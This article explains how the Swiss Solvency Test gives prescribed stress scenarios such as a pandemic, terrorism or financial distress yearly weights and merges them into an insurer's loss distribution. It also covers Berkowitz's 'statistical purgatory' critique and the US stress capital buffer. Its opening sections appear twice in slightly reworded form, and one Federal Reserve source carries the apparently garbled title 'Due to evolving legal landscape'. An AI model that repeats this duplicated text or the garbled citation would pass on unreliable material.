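# Attaching probabilities to prescribed stress scenarios in solvency and capital rules

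## What do capital rules measure, and why do some scenarios carry no probability?

Capital rules require insurers and banks to own more than they owe, by a margin that can absorb the losses of a very bad year. Much of the estimate of that margin comes from statistical models. Some supervisors also tell firms to evaluate prescribed scenarios, which are fixed descriptions of events such as a pandemic, a terrorist attack or a deep recession. Supervisors often do not state how likely these events are. In the Swiss Solvency Test, the capital regime for Swiss insurers, the supervisor has also given scenarios a yearly probability, called the scenario weight, which lets a firm merge the scenario with its statistical model. The method is of some interest outside finance, because catastrophes caused by AI also combine very large losses with disputed probabilities.

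### From a balance sheet to a loss distribution

An insurer collects premiums now and pays claims later, sometimes decades later, and a policyholder has no practical way to make sure the money will still be there. FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, therefore describes its solvency rules as a form of consumer protection in *The Swiss Solvency Test* (2018). Bank regulators also worry about lending. The US Federal Reserve's *Due to evolving legal landscape* (2024) describes capital as a cushion that absorbs losses, and the Fed wants large banks to have enough of it to keep lending through a severe recession.

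An insurer's available capital is the difference between the assets and obligations on its balance sheet. For example, an insurer with assets worth CHF 2,000 million and obligations worth CHF 1,700 million has CHF 300 million of available capital. The supervisor, FINMA, compares this with the capital that the rules require, which the Swiss test calls target capital. If the available capital falls short, FINMA can make the insurer reduce its risks or transfer its policies to another company.

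The required amount depends on how much the insurer might lose over the coming year. Haier and Pfeiffer (2012), in *Scenarios and their Aggregation in the Regulatory Risk Measurement Environment*, describe the steps for estimating this. The modeller picks the quantities that matter, such as interest rates and share prices, assumes how likely their movements are, and works out what each combination of movements would do to the firm's capital. The result is a loss distribution, which gives the probability of each size of yearly loss. The distribution is like a list of 10,000 simulated years, each with its own profit or loss, sorted from best to worst.

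A capital requirement has to be a single number, so the rules reduce the 10,000 simulated results to one. Value at risk is the loss that a firm has a stated probability of exceeding. At the 99% level, it is the loss that separates the worst 100 of the 10,000 simulated years from the rest. Expected shortfall at the same level is the average loss in those worst 100 years.

Suppose the insurer's yearly losses, counted as positive numbers, follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation CHF 100 million. The 99% point of a normal distribution is 2.326 standard deviations above the mean, so the 99% value at risk is CHF 232.6 million. To get the expected shortfall, divide the height of the standard bell curve at that point, 0.02665, by the tail probability, 0.01. The result is 2.665 standard deviations, or CHF 266.5 million. With CHF 300 million available, the insurer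 passes on either measure.

The two measures respond differently to losses far out in the tail. If the ten worst simulated years each cost CHF 1,000 million more, the expected shortfall would rise by CHF 100 million, but the value at risk would not change, because those years were already beyond the 99% point. This difference matters for scenarios because they are mostly about the far tail.

The Swiss test uses expected shortfall over the worst 1% of years. In FINMA's plain-language version, an insurer should come through a once-in-a-century event financially unscathed. The European Union's insurance rules, Solvency II, instead use value at risk at 99.5% over twelve months (Georgescu and Sales, *Bringing together stress testing and capital models*, on a blog for Bank of England staff). For the bell curve above, the Solvency II measure would be CHF 257.6 million, close to the Swiss figure.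 The two can differ more for distributions with more extreme losses.

### A loss with no probability

Each of these figures depends on a probability distribution, which the modeller has usually fitted to past data. The San Francisco Fed's *Stress Tests* (2005) argues for also testing firms against scenarios because models are only simplifications of reality. Some events have hardly any relevant history. Rebonato (2017), in *Stress Testing with Bayesian Nets and Related Techniques*, gives the example of a break-up of the euro, where it is unclear which historical period an analyst should look at.

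A scenario works around the missing data by assuming that the event happens. Haier and Pfeiffer, who worked at FINMA but wrote in a personal capacity, describe it as a "what if" exercise in which the supervisor fixes the "if" and the firm calculates the "what". The result depends on the firm, since the same fall in Swiss interest rates costs nothing to a company that has fully hedged against it and may cost an unhedged competitor a great deal. A firm's scenario loss is the extra loss it estimates it would suffer if the event happened.

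Suppose the insurer with CHF 300 million of capital estimates that a pandemic would cause a loss of CHF 400 million, which would make it insolvent. Whether its board should raise more capital depends on how often such a pandemic occurs. On the bell curve alone, losses exceed CHF 300 million about once in 740 years. If the pandemic occurs once in 50 years, it is by far the most likely cause of the company's failure, and the model has left it out. If it occurs once in 100,000 years, the board can reasonably leave its capital unchanged. The stress test gives the size of the loss but not its probability, so it doesn't help the board choose between these cases.

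The bell curve gives losses above CHF 400 million a probability of about one year in 32,000. That probability covers losses from any cause in the model, and the model may not include pandemics. Georgescu and Sales describe how this leaves management with a puzzle when a stress loss exceeds required capital, because the model may have failed or the stress may have been more severe than the standard the model is meant to meet.

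Jeremy Berkowitz, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, made the best-known complaint about scenarios without probabilities in *A Coherent Framework for Stress-Testing* (1999). He observed that a bank's risk model combines a distribution of market movements with pricing rules that turn those movements into gains and losses. A stress test applies the same pricing rules to different movements, so the bank ends up with an ordinary forecast, a stressed forecast and no rule for combining them. Berkowitz wrote that this leaves stress testing in a "statistical purgatory," because the bank has loss numbers but nobody can say whether to be concerned about them. He had heard that some firms generally ignored their stress tests for this reason.

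The lack of probabilities also makes outside review harder. Berkowitz argued that a regulator can reject a scenario that is plainly too mild, but the regulator and the bank would have to agree on the probability of unusual or even unprecedented events before the regulator could certify a scenario as sound.

Berkowitz's remedy was to give every scenario a probability, subjective if need be, and include both in the model. If a scenario has a 2% probability, the simulation draws from the stressed movements 2% of the time and from the ordinary ones 98% of the time, producing a single loss distribution. He thought this would help because the risk manager has to commit to a number and the bank can compare the combined forecast with what later happens. He conceded that the manager must still decide on the crisis probability, but said managers ought to be doing so anyway.

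One of his supporting arguments seems to me too strong, or at least hard to reconcile with his remedy. He offers a proof that the best forecast is not, in general, a weighted sum of the ordinary and stressed distributions. Yet when both sets of movements pass through the same pricing rules, mixing the inputs 98 to 2 also mixes the outputs 98 to 2, so his own combined forecast is such a sum, and it is easy to calculate once somebody supplies the 2%.

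## What do capital rules measure, and why do some scenarios carry no probability?

Capital rules require insurers and banks to own more than they owe, by a margin that can absorb the losses of a very bad year. Much of the estimate of that margin comes from statistical models. Some supervisors also tell firms to evaluate prescribed scenarios, which are fixed descriptions of events such as a pandemic, a terrorist attack or a deep recession. Supervisors often don't state how likely these events are. In the Swiss Solvency Test, the capital regime for Swiss insurers, the supervisor has also given scenarios a yearly probability, called the scenario weight, which lets a firm merge the scenario with its statistical model. The method is of some interest outside finance because catastrophes caused by AI also combine very large losses with disputed probabilities.

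### From a balance sheet to a loss distribution

An insurer collects premiums now and pays claims later, sometimes decades later, and policyholders have no practical way to make sure the money will still be there. FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, therefore describes its solvency rules as a form of consumer protection in *The Swiss Solvency Test* (2018). For banks, regulators also worry about lending. The US Federal Reserve's *Due to evolving legal landscape* (2024) describes capital as a cushion that absorbs losses, and the Fed wants large banks to have enough of it to keep lending through a severe recession.

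An insurer with assets worth CHF 2,000 million and obligations worth CHF 1,700 million has available capital of CHF 300 million, the difference between the two. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, compares this with the capital that the rules require, which the Swiss test calls target capital. If available capital is below target capital, FINMA can make the insurer reduce its risks or transfer its policies to another company.

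Calculating the required capital involves estimating how much the insurer might lose over the coming year. Haier and Pfeiffer (2012), in *Scenarios and their Aggregation in the Regulatory Risk Measurement Environment*, break this estimate into steps. The modeller picks the quantities that matter, such as interest rates and share prices, makes assumptions about how likely their movements are, and works out what each combination of movements would do to the firm's capital. The result is a loss distribution, which shows how likely each size of yearly loss is. One can picture it as 10,000 simulated years sorted from the largest profit to the largest loss.

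A capital requirement has to be a single number, so the rules reduce the 10,000 simulated results to one. Value at risk is the loss that a firm has a stated probability of exceeding. At the 99% level, it is the loss that separates the worst 100 of the 10,000 simulated years from the rest. Expected shortfall at the same level is the average loss in those worst 100 years.

Suppose the insurer's yearly losses, counted as positive numbers, follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation CHF 100 million. The 99% point of a normal distribution is 2.326 standard deviations above the mean, so the 99% value at risk is CHF 232.6 million. Dividing the height of the standard normal curve at that point, 0.02665, by the tail probability of 0.01 gives an expected shortfall of 2.665 standard deviations, or CHF 266.5 million. With CHF 300 million available, the insurer passes on either measure.

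The two measures respond differently to losses far out in the tail. If the ten worst simulated years each cost CHF 1,000 million more, the expected shortfall would rise by CHF 100 million, but the value at risk would not change, because those years were already beyond the 99% point. This difference matters for scenarios because they are mostly about the far tail.

The Swiss test uses expected shortfall over the worst 1% of years. FINMA explains this in plain language as meaning that an insurer should come through a once-in-a-century event financially unscathed. Solvency II, the European Union's insurance rules, uses value at risk at 99.5% over twelve months, as Georgescu and Sales explain in *Bringing together stress testing and capital models*, a post on a blog for Bank of England staff. For the bell curve above, that value at risk would be CHF 257.6 million, close to the Swiss figure. The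 two measures can differ more for distributions with more extreme losses.

### A loss with no probability

Each of these figures depends on a probability distribution that the modeller has usually fitted to the past. The San Francisco Fed's *Stress Tests* (2005) argues for also testing firms against scenarios because models are only simplifications of reality. Some events have hardly any relevant history. Rebonato's *Stress Testing with Bayesian Nets and Related Techniques* (2017) gives the example of a break-up of the euro, for which it is unclear what period an analyst should look at.

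A scenario gets around the missing data by assuming that the event happens. Haier and Pfeiffer, who worked at FINMA but wrote in a personal capacity, describe it as a "what if" exercise in which the supervisor fixes the "if" and the firm calculates the "what". The same event can affect firms differently. A given fall in Swiss interest rates costs a fully hedged company nothing but may cost an unhedged competitor a great deal. A firm's scenario loss is the extra loss it estimates it would suffer if the event happened.

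Suppose the insurer with CHF 300 million of capital calculates a scenario loss of CHF 400 million for a pandemic. In an otherwise average year, the pandemic would make it insolvent. Whether its board should raise more capital depends on how often such a pandemic occurs. On the bell curve alone, losses exceed CHF 300 million about once in 740 years. If the pandemic occurs once in 50 years, it is by far the most likely way for the company to fail, and the model leaves it out. The board can reasonably leave things as they are if the pandemic occurs only once in 100,000 years. The stress test doesn't help the board choose between these cases because it estimates only the size of the loss.

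The bell curve assigns a probability of about one year in 32,000 to losses above CHF 400 million. But that figure covers losses from any cause in the model, which may not include pandemics. Georgescu and Sales describe how this leaves management with a puzzle when a stress loss exceeds required capital, because the model may have failed or the stress may have been more severe than the standard the model is meant to meet.

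In *A Coherent Framework for Stress-Testing* (1999), Jeremy Berkowitz, then at the Federal Reserve Board, observed that a bank's risk model has two parts, a distribution of market movements and a set of pricing rules that turn those movements into gains and losses. A stress test applies the same pricing rules to different movements. The bank therefore ends up with two forecasts, one ordinary and one stressed, and no rule for combining them. Berkowitz wrote that this leaves stress testing in a "statistical purgatory", because the bank has loss numbers but nobody can say whether to be concerned about them. He had heard that some firms generally ignored their stress tests for this reason.

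The lack of probabilities also makes outside review harder. Berkowitz argued that a regulator can reject a scenario that is plainly too mild, but can certify one as sound only if the regulator and the bank agree on how likely unusual or even unheard-of events are.

Berkowitz's remedy was to give every scenario a probability, subjective if necessary, and include it in the model. If a scenario has a 2% probability, the simulation draws from the stressed movements 2% of the time and from the ordinary ones 98% of the time, producing a single loss distribution. He saw it as a benefit that the risk manager has to commit to a number and that the bank can compare the combined forecast with what later happens. He conceded that the manager must still choose the crisis probability, but added that managers should be doing so anyway.

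One of his supporting arguments is hard to reconcile with this remedy. He offers a proof that the best forecast is not, in general, a weighted sum of the ordinary and stressed distributions. But his own combined forecast is such a sum, because when both sets of movements pass through the same pricing rules, mixing the inputs 98 to 2 also mixes the outputs 98 to 2. The calculation is easy, but someone must first supply the 2% probability.

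Riccardo Rebonato, a finance professor and former risk manager, took up the complaint in *How to Escape the Statistical Purgatory of Stress Testing*, a set of slides for a talk. He quotes, among others, Aragones, Blanco and Dowd, who in 2001 imagined a stress test showing that a firm would go bust, asked whether the firm should act on it, and answered that one cannot say. Rebonato argues that a useful stress test has to tell a manager whether to worry, and that knowing a loss is possible is not enough for that. He would settle for a probability of the right order of magnitude, which he proposes to get from diagrams of cause and effect. The pandemic example supports him, since a manager who knows only that the event is nearer to once in 50 years than to once in 100,000 already knows enough to worry.

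Berkowitz's claim that it is impossible to act on stress test results without probabilities is a little too strong. A firm that can buy protection against a pandemic for almost nothing should buy it without estimating the probability. But capital is expensive, and a firm that held enough for every disaster anyone could describe would be unable to operate.

### How a scenario reaches required capital

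Haier and Pfeiffer note that the impact of a scenario "might or might not" raise the capital that a supervisor requires. Where it does, there are three main ways of doing it:

- The supervisor runs the scenario as a separate test and sets capital so that the firm can survive it. Nobody states a probability.
- The rules declare a shock to stand for a given rarity, such as a 1-in-200-year event, and the loss from that shock becomes the capital charge for the risk in question. European insurance rules do this for several risks.
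- The supervisor or the firm gives the scenario a weight and adds it to the loss distribution, and required capital comes from the new distribution. The Swiss formula does this with a copy of the distribution shifted by the scenario loss.

The US stress capital buffer is a current example of a separate test. The Federal Reserve (2020) introduced it to combine the results of its yearly stress test with its other capital requirements. According to the Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), a large bank must hold top-quality capital equal to at least 4.5% of its assets, with riskier assets counting for more, plus the buffer, plus a surcharge if the bank is important to the global financial system. Goldman Sachs has a buffer of 3.4% and a surcharge of 3.5%, so its total requirement is 11.4%.

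The scenario determines the middle number. The Federal Reserve projects each bank's balance sheet through a hypothetical recession lasting a little over two years and finds the largest fall in its capital ratio. According to the Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026), the buffer is that fall plus four quarters of dividends, with a floor of 2.5%. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment peaks at 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%. The Federal Reserve (2026) estimated that the 32 banks in the test would lose a total of nearly $708 billion and that their combined capital ratio would drop from 12.8% to 11.2%.

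This calculation doesn't use the probability of the recession. When the Federal Reserve (2026) published the scenario in February, it warned readers not to treat it as a forecast. The Fed chooses how severe the scenario is, but severity is hard to compare between years. Output falls by 7.8% in the 2025 scenario and 4.6% in the 2026 scenario, but share prices and commercial property prices fall further in the 2026 scenario. Without probabilities, there is no common scale for judging which recession is rarer. *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (2026), a mathematical paper on scenario design, still describes the central difficulty as the need for a useful scenario to be both severe and plausible.

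A single scenario also leaves out other possible disasters. The Levy Economics Institute objects that interest rates fall in the Federal Reserve's recession scenario, so the test never covers high unemployment and high rates together. Judging how serious this omission is requires some idea of how likely that combination is, and the lack of such a probability is the problem Berkowitz calls purgatory.

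The 2026 results did not change any bank's buffer because the Board had voted in February to keep the existing buffers until 2027, so that it could first take public comments on its models. Of the 33 banks on the June list, 14 had a buffer of exactly 2.5%, two of them because their buffers were not yet based on a stress test. The Federal Reserve (2026) finalized its stress test reforms on 30 September 2026 by a vote of 6 to 1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Board will now seek comment on its scenarios and models every year. From the 2028 cycle, each buffer will be based on the average of a bank's two latest tests.

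A supervisor can act on a loss that has no probability attached, as the Federal Reserve has done since 2020. It still has to judge how bad a recession banks should be able to survive, and it makes that judgment when it chooses a 10% unemployment rate or a 39% fall in property prices. Attaching a weight to the scenario would make part of the judgment explicit as a number. But Berkowitz's probabilities could be subjective, and a number that a supervisor or risk manager has simply chosen may contain no more information about the world than the choice of severity did.

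## How does the Swiss Solvency Test add scenarios to a loss distribution?

The *Technical document on the Swiss Solvency Test* (2006) lists the supervisor's chosen scenario probabilities in a short table and gives insurers a formula for applying them. The Federal Office of Private Insurance, which issued the document, supervised Swiss insurers until it became part of FINMA in 2009. An insurer using the standard model (the supervisor's common model) first calculates a loss distribution for its market and insurance risks. It then estimates its loss in each prescribed scenario and merges most of these losses with the distribution, a step called scenario aggregation. Swiss use of the method has changed since 2006, though *Scenario Aggregation for Solvency Regulation* (Cambou and Filipović, 2013) still described the same formula.

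Luder (2005), in *Swiss Solvency Test in Non-life Insurance*, gave two reasons for including scenarios. The statistical model omitted some risks, and some of its assumptions were too optimistic, such as that market movements follow a normal distribution. A better model of extreme years might have solved the second problem without scenarios, but the Federal Office of Private Insurance's *White Paper of the Swiss Solvency Test* (2004) rejected that option as too complicated for regulatory purposes.

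### The scenarios and their weights

The 2006 table has separate columns for life, non-life and health insurers. Non-life insurers cover such things as buildings, cars, accidents and liability.

| Scenario | Yearly weight | Life | Non-life | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 1% | yes | yes | yes |
| Industrial accident | 0.5% | | yes | |
| Bus accident on a works outing | 0.5% | | yes | yes |
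| Rise in disability | 0.5% | yes | | |
| Rise in sickness allowances | 0.5% | | | yes |
| Financial distress | 0.5% | yes | yes | yes |
| Claims provisions 10% too low | 0.5% | | yes | yes |
| Loss of all policyholders under 45 | 0.5% | | | yes |
| Terrorism | 0.5% | yes | yes | yes |
| Longer lives than expected | 0.5% | yes | | |
| Global deflation | 0.1% | yes | yes | yes |
| Six historical market crises | 0.1% each | yes | yes | yes |
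| Default of reinsurers | calculated by the firm | yes | yes | yes |
| Panic in a football stadium | none, evaluated only | | yes | yes |
| Hailstorm | none, evaluated only | | yes | |
| Total without reinsurer default | | 3.7% | 4.2% | 4.7% |

The totals are surprisingly high. A non-life insurer has to assume that some scenario from the list happens about once in 24 years. Among 10,000 simulated years, 420 would contain a scenario, but expected shortfall depends only on the worst 100. If most of the scenario losses were large, scenario years would make up nearly all of the worst 100, and the statistical model would have little influence on required capital.

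The office's chapter on scenarios lists these weights but derives only the one for reinsurer default. According to Luder, the supervisor selected the scenarios to be roughly 100-year events. In the 2006 table, only the pandemic has that frequency, and the other fixed weights correspond to once in 200 or once in 1,000 years. The pandemic weight has some historical basis, since the office mentions three influenza pandemics in the 20th century, of which only the one in 1918–19 killed tens of millions. The office offers no similar history for the 0.5% on terrorism or the 0.1% on deflation. Since every fixed weight is 1%, 0.5% or 0.1%, the office was probably aiming for the right order of magnitude. Cambou and Filipović call the weights "auxiliary probabilities" and note that they generally differ from the probabilities of the events themselves.

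The pandemic scenario, one of the most detailed, takes its Swiss health figures from a study for the Federal Office of Public Health. In a population of about 7.2 million, 4.5 million people fall ill, 33,000 go to hospital and 42,000 die, and the country loses 12 million days of work. In financial markets, shares in transport and tourism companies fall by 50% and bank shares by 25%, while pharmaceutical shares rise by 25%. Short-term Swiss interest rates fall by 0.37 percentage points, and the extra interest that the riskiest borrowers pay rises by 4 percentage points. An insurer may assume that it is affected in proportion to its market share, unless its customers are unusual, for example if many work in hospitals.

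The Federal Office of Private Insurance (2006) explained to insurance groups how to extend the pandemic scenario to other countries. A group with British business multiplies the Swiss hospital figures by 11, because Britain has about 60 million inhabitants to Switzerland's 7 million and a higher assumed death rate. The office also accepted different assumptions from a company that could defend them convincingly, so two groups with the same business could calculate different scenario losses.

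The industrial accident is an explosion in a chemical factory that releases toxic gas. The office suggests a factory with 500 employees near a town of 20,000 people. The gas affects 2,000 residents, of whom 20 die and 200 become disabled. It also affects 100 employees, of whom 10 die and 30 become disabled. The explosion itself kills and injures more employees. The factory is a total loss and stays shut for four months, and there are claims for polluted water and broken windows in the surrounding area. The insurer works out which of these costs its own policies would cover, so a firm that doesn't insure factories may lose very little.

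The terrorism scenario has no such story. The insurer picks the other scenario that a terrorist act would be most likely to trigger and that its policies would cover, and uses that scenario's loss. A non-life insurer might pick the chemical explosion. Since the two scenarios each have a weight of 0.5%, the result is the same as for a single explosion scenario with a weight of 1%.

By copying a loss, the office avoids having to describe an attack, but the copied loss can leave out much of the damage. Earlier in the same chapter, the Federal Office of Private Insurance gives the example of a dirty bomb in a European city and tells insurers to include its effects on financial markets and the economy. The chemical explosion scenario includes no fall in share prices, so an insurer that copies its loss assumes that a terrorist attack would not affect financial markets.

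Reinsurer default is the only scenario whose weight comes from a calculation. Reinsurers insure other insurers. The office assumes a 10% chance of a market-wide downgrade of reinsurers by credit rating agencies. The insurer multiplies this by the average default probability of its reinsurers after the downgrade, counting those it depends on most more heavily. If the downgrade left all of them with a BBB+ rating, which the office equates with a 0.20% default probability, the weight would be 10% × 0.20% = 0.02%, or once in 5,000 years. In the scenario, the insurer loses half of what its reinsurers already owe it and half of their contribution to a new large claim, and has to buy replacement cover. Outsiders can question each input because its value is stated.

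Insurers are also supposed to add scenarios for their own risks. They are not allowed to invent a scenario that earns them money, but they can include a prescribed scenario that produces a profit. FINMA's *Swiss Solvency Test* (2006), a set of slides on a 2005 trial of the rules, lists some of the scenarios that insurers added, including two nuclear catastrophes with weights of 0.1% and 0.5%. The two events may have differed, but two firms could also have given the same event different weights.

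### From scenario losses to one distribution

The Federal Office of Private Insurance calls a year without any scenario a normal year. Let L be the insurer's loss in a normal year. The statistical model gives the distribution of this loss, F₀(x), which is the probability that L is at most x. Each scenario j, from 1 to m, has a weight pⱼ and a scenario loss ℓⱼ, which the office defines as the expected reduction in the insurer's year-end capital due to the scenario.

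The office first assumes that at most one scenario happens in a year, and that it happens only once. The probability of a normal year is then whatever the scenarios leave over:

p₀ = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ)

For a non-life insurer with the weights in the table, p₀ is 95.8%. The office considers the assumption acceptable because the scenarios are few and rare, and Luder also calls it a simplification. If the non-life scenarios were independent of one another, two or more would happen in the same year about once in 1,300 years. That is seven or eight of the 10,000 simulated years, and many of those would be among the worst 100. Some disasters also tend to happen together. For example, a pandemic that halves the value of tourism shares makes a wider financial crisis more likely.

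The next assumption concerns the rest of the year. Suppose a factory explosion costs the insurer CHF 100 million. The office assumes that every possible result for the year becomes CHF 100 million worse and that nothing else changes. A year with the explosion therefore has a total loss of at most x exactly when the loss from everything else is at most x − 100. For any scenario j, the loss distribution is

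Fⱼ(x) = F₀(x − ℓⱼ)

On a graph, this is the original curve moved to the right by the scenario loss.

The office admits that the shift is not always valid, because a scenario that affects other risks would also change the shape of the curve, but it ignores this change for simplicity. In 2004, the Federal Office of Private Insurance had observed that markets may become more correlated in a crisis and allowed scenario distributions with a different shape. Luder defended the shift by arguing that a large insurance loss may disturb capital markets for a short time, but that the connection is much weaker over a full year. His argument is plausible for a factory explosion but less convincing for a pandemic or a market crash, since other prices would probably be unusually volatile in such a year.

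Finally, the office mixes the normal year and the scenario years according to their probabilities. The chance that the loss is at most x is the chance of a normal year times F₀(x), plus the corresponding product for each scenario:

F(x) = p₀F₀(x) + p₁F₀(x − ℓ₁) + … + pₘF₀(x − ℓₘ)

The insurer calculates its expected shortfall from this new distribution. This is simpler than Berkowitz's mixture because the insurer doesn't need to rerun its model for each scenario. It needs the scenario loss and a copy of the distribution it already has.

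Adding an independent random loss Z to L gives the same result. Z equals ℓⱼ with probability pⱼ and zero with probability p₀. If Z is ℓⱼ, then L + Z is at most x exactly when L is at most x − ℓⱼ. Because L and Z are independent, the probability that Z is ℓⱼ and L is at most x − ℓⱼ is pⱼ × F₀(x − ℓⱼ). Adding these products for all values of Z, including zero, gives the formula for F(x), the probability that L + Z is at most x.

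The office explains this with two baskets. One contains the statistical model's possible results, and the other contains the scenario losses and many zeros. A simulation draws once from each basket and adds the two numbers. An insurer that already has 10,000 simulated years can therefore include the scenarios by adding a second random draw to each year.

The two-basket version assumes that the draws are independent, so drawing "pandemic" from the second basket has no effect on the draw from the first. The insurer includes the average market loss from the pandemic in ℓⱼ, but the remaining market movements are as likely to be good or bad as in any other year. The method also adds Z to every model, however cautious the model already is, which Cambou and Filipović later criticised.

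### What one scenario does to required capital

Without scenarios, the example insurer has a standard deviation of CHF 100 million and an expected shortfall of CHF 266.5 million. This calculation adds one scenario with a loss of CHF 500 million and a weight of 0.5%. Amounts in the formulas below are in millions of francs.

The insurer first finds the 99% value at risk, q, of the mixed distribution from this equation:

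0.995 × P(normal-year loss > q) + 0.005 × P(normal-year loss + 500 > q) = 0.01

There is no simple expression for q, so the Federal Office of Private Insurance suggests solving for it numerically. Here q is 257.1, compared with 232.6 before.

For a normal distribution, the expected shortfall then has an explicit formula. Write α for the tail probability of 1%, σ for the standard deviation, φ for the height of the standard bell curve and Φ for its cumulative probability. The normal year counts as scenario 0, with ℓ₀ = 0. With losses as positive numbers, the office's formula becomes

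ES = (1/α) × the sum over j of pⱼ × [σ φ((q − ℓⱼ)/σ) + ℓⱼ Φ((ℓⱼ − q)/σ)]

Each term in the sum is one kind of year's contribution to the average loss beyond q. In a year with scenario j, the total loss is ℓⱼ plus σ times a standard normal variable. The fixed part, ℓⱼ, counts whenever the total loss exceeds q, which happens with probability Φ((ℓⱼ − q)/σ). The random part contributes σ φ((q − ℓⱼ)/σ), because the integral of zφ(z) from any a to infinity is φ(a). Dividing the sum by α gives the average loss over the worst 1% of years. Without scenarios, the formula reduces to σ φ(q/σ)/α, which gives the original 266.5.

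For the example insurer, the worst 1% of years now looks like this:

| Kind of year | Share of the worst 1% | Average loss in those years | Contribution to expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 50.4% | 288.9 | 145.5 |
| Scenario year | 49.6% | 502.1 | 249.2 |
| Total | 100% | | 394.7 |

Expected shortfall rises from CHF 266.5 million to about CHF 395 million because the scenario happens in 50 of the 10,000 simulated years, and nearly all of those 50 are among the worst 100. They replace 50 of the milder years previously in that group. Half of the worst 100 years now have an average loss of about CHF 500 million, and the other half average about CHF 289 million.

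The insurer has CHF 300 million of available capital, so it passed before and now fails. The full Swiss requirement is somewhat higher still, because target capital also includes a market value margin, which compensates another company for the risk of taking over the policies if the insurer gets into trouble. In the 2005 trial, this margin made up 10% to 40% of target capital. The prescribed scenarios affect the other part of target capital, the expected shortfall.

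The extra capital is large compared with the expected cost of the scenario. A loss of CHF 500 million with a yearly probability of 0.5% costs CHF 2.5 million a year on average, while the required amount rises by CHF 128 million. The requirement depends only on the worst 1% of years, and an event with a probability of 0.5% can account for half of them.

The same scenario would raise the 99% value at risk by only CHF 25 million, much less than it raises expected shortfall. If the scenario loss were CHF 1,000 million, value at risk would stay at about CHF 257 million, but expected shortfall would be about CHF 645 million. In the slides on the 2005 trial, FINMA reports that the reinsurer default scenario raised required capital by up to 8% with expected shortfall, but by at most 3.5% with value at risk.

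To see how much the simplified shift matters, suppose the same insurer's other risks all become twice as volatile in a scenario year, raising the standard deviation from CHF 100 million to CHF 200 million. Expected shortfall rises only from CHF 395 million to about CHF 400 million, because most scenario years are among the worst 1% in either case and expected shortfall depends on the average loss in those years. The office's simplification therefore makes little difference for a rare scenario with a very large loss, provided the average loss is right.

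Uncertainty about the scenario loss can matter more. The CHF 500 million is an average over the ways the event might unfold. If the actual loss were equally likely to be CHF 400 million or CHF 600 million, expected shortfall would hardly change. But if it were equally likely to be zero or CHF 1,000 million, the formula would still give CHF 395 million, because the average is the same. The correct figure would be about CHF 457 million, because the harmless cases would drop out of the worst 1% and ordinary bad years would take their place. A terrorist attack could easily be this kind of event, since an insurer's loss depends on whether it covers the target.

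### Double counting and scenarios without weights

The formula requires F₀ to describe years in which no scenario happens. If the statistical model already includes an event, adding a scenario for it makes the insurer hold capital for the same risk twice. Suppose the example insurer's model already included a 0.5% chance of the CHF 500 million loss, so that the model alone gave an expected shortfall of CHF 395 million. Adding the scenario would raise the expected shortfall to about CHF 504 million, though the insurer's business would be no riskier.

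The Federal Office of Private Insurance therefore distinguishes two types of scenario. Type 1 scenarios concern risks that the statistical model leaves out, and the insurer aggregates them with the loss distribution. Type 2 scenarios concern risks that the model already covers. The insurer still estimates the loss from these, but the estimate does not directly affect target capital. The office wanted these estimates because they show people the size of a risk and can lead an insurer to correct its model's assumptions.

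Two accident scenarios illustrate the rule. In the type 2 scenario, part of a football stadium with 10,000 people in it collapses and causes a panic. Fifty people die, 50 become permanently disabled and 2,400 suffer other injuries. The victims have different insurers, so each company pays according to its market share. The standard model already simulates such market-wide accidents by drawing a random number of large events and a random size for each.

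In the type 1 scenario, a bus carrying 50 people on a company outing crashes, killing 15 and permanently disabling 25. The accident is smaller than the stadium panic, but one insurer covers everybody on the bus. An insurer with a 10% market share would pay for about 5 deaths and 5 disabilities after the stadium panic, and for all 15 deaths and 25 disabilities after the bus crash. The standard model does not include accidents in which one company bears the whole loss, so the office gives the bus crash a weight of 0.5%. Hail, like the stadium panic, is type 2 because the model already simulates it.

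The rule is harder to apply to financial markets. The standard model already includes movements in share prices and interest rates, yet the office also aggregates a financial distress scenario and six historical crises, including the stock market crash of 1987. In the financial distress scenario, shares, property and hedge funds lose 30%, interest rates rise by 3 percentage points, a quarter of customers cancel their policies and the insurer's credit rating falls below investment grade. A simplified calculation in the same document assumes a yearly share volatility of 25%. A normal distribution with that volatility and a mean of zero produces a fall of at least 30% in about one year in nine. The full combination of events in the scenario is much rarer, but the model already covers part of it.

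The office includes these crises anyway because it thought a normal distribution made extreme market years look too rare, which is Luder's second reason for using scenarios. An exact correction would add only the missing probability. If the true chance of a given crash were 0.1% and the model already gave it 0.04%, the scenario should have a weight of 0.06%. The office instead assigned 0.1% to every historical crisis, whatever an insurer's own model contained. The standard method therefore double counts some probability, and Cambou and Filipović later listed confusion about double counting among the method's problems.

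An insurer with an internal model (its own model, approved by the supervisor) can more easily avoid the overlap. It can include pandemics directly in its loss distribution and then treat the pandemic scenario as type 2. But someone still has to decide whether the model fully covers the event. For example, a model might include the scenario's rise in deaths but not its fall in share prices. Aggregating the whole scenario would then count the deaths twice, and leaving it out would omit the market losses.

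In the 2005 trial, scenarios raised expected shortfall by 5% to 50%, according to FINMA. The example insurer's 48% increase is near the top of this range, although it comes from a single scenario. One insurer in the trial estimated that the pandemic would cost it three times its available capital, and the analysts removed it from their chart as an outlier. They thought the scenarios' overall effect seemed too high and planned to adjust some of them. They made the same comment about two of the historical market crises, the 1987 crash and the 1990 fall in Japanese shares.

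The slides don't compare the scenarios with any independent estimate of how much capital insurers needed. The supervisor may have had good reasons to think that the trial's scenarios were too severe. But adjusting a scenario because its effect on capital looks too high requires a prior view of how much capital is right. The resulting weights and losses partly reflect that view, as well as the supervisor's beliefs about pandemics or market crashes.

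## How has Switzerland's use of the method changed since 2006?

In 2006, an insurer using the standard model had to add a fixed list of scenarios to its loss distribution, with weights the supervisor had chosen. Since 2017 at the latest, a scenario has counted in target capital only if the insurer's model does not capture it well enough, and adding it with a weight is one of three possible corrections. By August 2023, insurers that used only unadjusted standard models no longer had to count any scenarios unless FINMA ordered them to.

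### From a fixed list to a test of the model

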